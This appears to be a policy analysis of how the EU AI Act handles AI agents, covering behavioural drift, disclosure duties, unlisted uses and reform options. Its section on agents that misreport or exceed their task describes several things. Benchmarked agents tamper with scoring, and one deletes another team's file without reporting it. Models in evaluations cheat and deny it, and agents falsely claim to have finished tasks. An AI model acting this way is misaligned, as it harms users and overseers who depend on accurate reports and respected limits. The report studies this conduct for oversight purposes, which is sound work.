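Under Article 43(4), a change that a system makes as it learns is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the initial assessment. This could cover an agent that remembers when each recruiter likes to hold interviews. A provider would stretch the rule too far by writing that the agent "adapts to recruiters' preferences" and using that to cover a change in how it ranks career gaps, because nobody determined that change in advance.

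The Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product law, helps little. It treats a software update as creating a new product if the update changes the product's functions or performance in a way the maker did not anticipate and alters or increases the risk, and if the modified product then reaches the market. Nannini and colleagues point out that drift has no such moment of release. It is also hard to say who carried out the modification, since the provider built the memory, the recruiters filled it and the agent drew the conclusion.

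The paper's strongest claim is that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot be placed on the EU market. A provider must be able to show that its agent still behaves within the limits the provider assessed. If the provider cannot distinguish ordinary variation from a lasting change, it cannot tell whether a substantial modification has occurred, so it cannot show that it meets the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale.

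This reasoning is convincing about what the Act will require, but not about when. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the requirements were already binding, but those for Annex III systems apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, the high-risk rules do not keep a recruitment agent whose behaviour drifts off the market.

Agents sold before that date may be exempt from the high-risk rules for longer. New memories arguably don't change an agent's design, so an old agent could come to behave very differently and still be exempt.

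Nannini and colleagues also describe what a provider could do about drift. The provider would regularly save snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare the agent's behaviour with the original assessment, set thresholds that trigger a review, and record how it decides whether a change is substantial. For example, the software company could have the recruitment agent rank the same 200 test applications every month, using the memories it had built up. If people with career gaps fell sharply in the ranking, the company would investigate and, if necessary, restore an earlier snapshot.

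Knowing what to measure is difficult. The company would find the problem with career gaps only if some of its test applications had them. Nannini and colleagues cite a study of agents working together in which drift was measurable but did not grow steadily, so a monthly test could miss a sudden change. They accept that nobody has yet published adequate methods for evaluating drift in such groups.

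Data protection authorities have been quicker to address agents' memories. In February 2026 the Spanish authority published 71 pages of guidance on agents. The authority wants companies to keep memories from different users and tasks separate, limit how long they store them, and be able to erase them. These measures also make an agent easier to test, so they would help companies comply with the AI Act.

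### Agents that misreport their work or exceed their task

An agent can truthfully say that it is an AI acting for Lena and then falsely tell her that it has cancelled her old booking. Article 50(1) covers the first statement but not the second. The Guidelines call for an agent to disclose again that it is an AI when it reports to its user, but this only reminds Lena that an AI wrote the report.

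The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, measures how often such conduct occurs in tests. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models, and each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

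| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Two agents that give the same notice can therefore behave very differently. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, the likely range is 1.2% to 7.8%.

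These figures come from scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, so they do not measure how often agents cheat in offices. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge how closely the tests resemble ordinary work. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

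A model that does well on one hazard may do badly on another. Faisal reports that the companies' ranking largely reversed on a test of resisting hidden instructions in material that an agent reads, with Google's newest models among the strongest. A buyer should therefore look at several results and test the finished agent on its own tasks.

Asking an agent what it did is a weak safeguard. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that a British safety evaluation also found agents taking unauthorised actions online. Nannini and colleagues cite a study of agents in real use in which some reported finishing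 a task when the state of the computer showed they had not.

User reports suggest that people complain more often about agents going too far than about agents cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public posts about misbehaving agents and uses an AI model to classify them. Of its 3,607 reports, 43.4% involved an agent doing more than the user wanted, 17.2% involved destructive actions, and 6.0% involved reward hacking. A report can fall into several categories. Most of the harm was minor or negligible, but 121 reports described severe harm. The reports show what kinds of trouble people notice, but they can't be used to estimate how often it occurs, because nobody has verified them and the number of tasks that went well is unknown.

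The European Commission states in the Guidelines that a system can comply with Article 50 and still be unlawful under other provisions, so it does not treat the article as a rule on conduct. For high-risk agents, the requirements on logs, oversight and robustness address conduct directly, but a log helps only if it does not depend on the agent's own account. For example, the payment system should record whether a refund went through, and the e-mail server should record whether a message was sent.

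Limits on an agent also have to work when the agent ignores its instructions. Nannini and colleagues write that telling a model not to delete files is a suggestion, not a security control. If an agent only has to summarise e-mails, its mailbox connection should let it read messages but not send or delete them.

The AI Act requires none of this for an agent that isn't high-risk, such as Lena's. From December 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules will make producers of defective software strictly liable for certain damage. Some victims may get compensation under these rules, but the rules don't give Lena a log showing what happened.

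### Agents put to uses that nobody listed

When a company sets up a general office agent to screen job applicants, either the agent's provider or the company can become responsible under the Act for meeting the high-risk requirements.

The Act protects people much less when its lists omit a use. Suppose a letting agency gives an agent 60 applications for a flat and asks for the best five. Annex III does not mention private tenancies, so the agent would not be high-risk for this use unless it also assessed applicants' creditworthiness. If it chatted with the applicants, it would have to tell them that it is AI. If it only read their forms, the Act would not require any notice, log or explanation, though data protection law might still help the applicants.

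Under Article 7 of the Act, the Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III without a new law if they fall within one of its eight areas and pose a risk comparable to that of the uses already listed. Tenant selection might fit under access to essential private services. Using an agent to decide whom a sports club expels fits none of the areas, so only the Parliament and the Council could make that use high-risk.

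Other EU laws fill only part of this gap. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the General Product Safety Regulation probably does not cover software sold without a physical product. The Cyber Resilience Act covers much networked software, but it addresses attacks on the software rather than harm to people from its normal operation. It may not cover an agent offered purely as a web service. So for many agents that are not high-risk, no EU rule requires the provider to show in advance that the agent is safe for the people it affects.

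Standards bodies can also leave agents out on purpose. The group writing a cybersecurity standard for web browsers under the Cyber Resilience Act agreed to exclude browsers with agent functions, according to Nannini and colleagues. This may let the group finish the standard sooner, but the standard won't cover the browsers that can do the most on a user's behalf.

Article 50(1) avoids this problem because it has no list of uses. An agent put to a completely new use must still tell the people it talks to that it is an AI. The article also applies to free and open-source systems, which the Act otherwise largely exempts unless they are high-risk or prohibited.

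### What critics and defenders say

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that three features of the Act make it a poor fit for agents, though they accept that its approach may suit traditional AI and even generative AI. The Act regulates separate models and systems, while many risks arise only once an agent is working in a particular setting. It relies on providers to disclose information, although responsibility is spread over many companies. It also has authorities check periodically, so they have little ability to intervene while an agent is acting.

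The Future Society's 2025 report raises doubts about the standards, but these are not independent of *Regulating AI Agents*, because two of the three people who wrote that paper work at The Future Society.

Not every critic wants more rules. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the July amendments only bought time. Companies that share this view could also argue that a detailed law on agents would soon be out of date, because the products it described would no longer be sold.

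Defenders of the Act point to its technology-neutral definition. The Act regulates AI systems by what they do, so legislators do not need to amend it whenever developers find a new way to build one. Nannini and colleagues describe this as a deliberate choice, though they criticize the Act's treatment of drift. The definition has worked in practice, because the Act was drafted before today's agents existed and applies to them without amendment.

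The Guidelines of July 2026 strengthened this defence, but they answered only some of the earlier criticisms:

| Criticism before July 2026 | Did the Guidelines answer it? |
|---|---|
| It is unclear whether the Act covers agents | Largely, since they name agents as covered by Article 50(1) |
| The Commission offers no specific guidance on agents | Yes, for Article 50, but not for the high-risk rules |
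| Strangers whom an agent contacts may not learn that it is AI | Yes, where the agent is reasonably likely to deal with them directly |
| Attackers can make one agent pass for another | Partly, since they suggest verifiable identities but do not require them |
| Drift does not fit the idea of a substantial modification | No |
| The standards may not cover agents properly | No |
| Responsibility is spread over many companies | No, though the July amendments improved cooperation between suppliers |

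The critics' case is therefore weaker on notices than it was a year ago, but it remains strong on conduct and drift. A neutral definition brings the agent under the law without specifying how to measure what it does.

### How quickly can the rules change?

CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 about 38 months after the Commission first asked for harmonised standards, and it gained legal effect 41 months after that request. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated in March 2025 that the length of tasks agents can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it.

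| Change | Time |
|---|---|
| First harmonised standard, from request to legal effect | 41 months |
| Amending law of July 2026, from proposal to entry into force | 8 months |
| The Guidelines, from consultation draft to final text | About 2 months |
| Doubling of agents' task length on METR's 2025 estimate | About 7 months |

At that rate, task length grows about 58-fold in 41 months. If agents could handle five-minute tasks when the Commission sent its request, they would handle tasks of almost five hours by the time the first standard took effect. METR's estimate predates today's models and is based mostly on software tasks, so recent growth may well differ, but even at a much slower rate, agents would advance far beyond what they could do when the standards were requested.

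As agents take on longer tasks, some rules are more likely than others to go out of date. A duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI works as well for a five-hour task as for a five-minute one. A logging standard is more at risk because its drafters may assume that a person can read the whole log of a run, which stops being true when an agent works for days and makes thousands of tool calls. Later revisions could be faster than the first standard, which took unusually long because the committee had to start a whole programme.

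Buscemi and colleagues describe the same problem from the regulator's side. A company can change its practice in days or weeks, while national guidance may take months and amending a standard or the Act takes years. They see codes of practice and similar documents as a way to bridge this gap. Their example is Covenance, an Italian start-up whose agent helps companies write data protection assessments. When Covenance tested the agent with experts in a pilot scheme, it could not yet tell exactly how to meet Article 50. The Marking Code has since provided that guidance.

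This supports the defenders' argument that softer documents can adapt quickly, though the Marking Code does not mention agents. But moving quickly meant that companies could not comment on the call for agents to name their principals, which the Commission added after the public consultation. The Guidelines also remain non-binding, however quickly the Commission revises them.

### When could the rules change before the end of 2028?

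The European Commission has promised to review the Guidelines "as soon as necessary" in light of experience, technology and court decisions. It has not set a date. Other opportunities have deadlines:

| Date | What happens | How it could help with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | The Commission assesses whether to change Annex III and the list of banned practices | It could propose uses such as tenant selection |
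| 2 August 2027 | Each Member State must have at least one regulatory sandbox | Companies could test agents with memory under supervision |
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due | It could explain how to watch for drift |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules for Annex III systems begin | Assessments and incident reports will supply the first real evidence |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules for Annex I products begin, and the Commission must have evaluated Article 50 | It could propose to cover people whom an agent affects without contacting them |

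Article 112 requires both the yearly assessment and the evaluation of Article 50. The evaluation must consider which AI systems need additional transparency measures and whether Annex III needs new areas, but by then the Commission will have had only eight months of experience with the high-risk rules. The Parliament and the Council would still have to approve any amendment, so a new duty for agents is unlikely to apply before 2029 unless the Commission starts early.

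Sandboxes, in which companies test systems together with the authorities, could produce evidence sooner. In the Covenance pilot, Buscemi and colleagues found that the agent was at first vulnerable to manipulation and that results differed considerably between English, Italian and French. The company had to pay for its own computing, which limited how much it could test. Agents that work for hours cost more to test than chatbots, so small companies may need help with these costs if sandboxes are to be useful for agents.

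### Possible reforms

Giving agents identifiers, letting the people they affect access logs, and setting a standard for disclosure would address much of what the present rules miss.

An agent identifier would be a signed digital record that shows which provider's agent is acting and for whom. Each agent in a chain would pass it on, so the booking agent could still name Lena. The European Commission suggests something similar with its identity wallets, and NIST is working on the technical side. The main objection is privacy, because every service in the chain could learn who Lena is and track what she asks for. To limit this, the record could replace her name with a reference number and reveal the name only to the restaurant. An identifier would show who is responsible when an agent cheats, but would not prevent it.

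Letting people see the logs of decisions that affect them would help where an agent's account is unreliable. Applicant 87 from the earlier example has a right to an explanation but not to the log behind it. The law could entitle her to the entries that concern her, including reports from other agents. Companies would object that logs contain trade secrets and other people's data. An extract of five or six entries would meet most of that objection and still let her compare the company's explanation with what the agent did. It would be worth giving the same right to people who are refused a flat or have a contract cancelled by an agent that is not high-risk, although this would require a larger change to the Act.

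A disclosure standard would give providers and inspectors a common test of whether an agent identifies itself. The test could include a call that an employee hands to a colleague, a message that passes through two other agents, and an instruction to pose as a human. The standard would also set how many times to repeat each case and how many failures to allow. Under the present law, following the standard would not create a presumption of conformity with Article 50. If it took 41 months from now to develop, it would arrive in 2030. The AI Office could publish the test cases much sooner, as an annex to the Guidelines, and let CEN and CENELEC turn them into a standard once companies have tried them.
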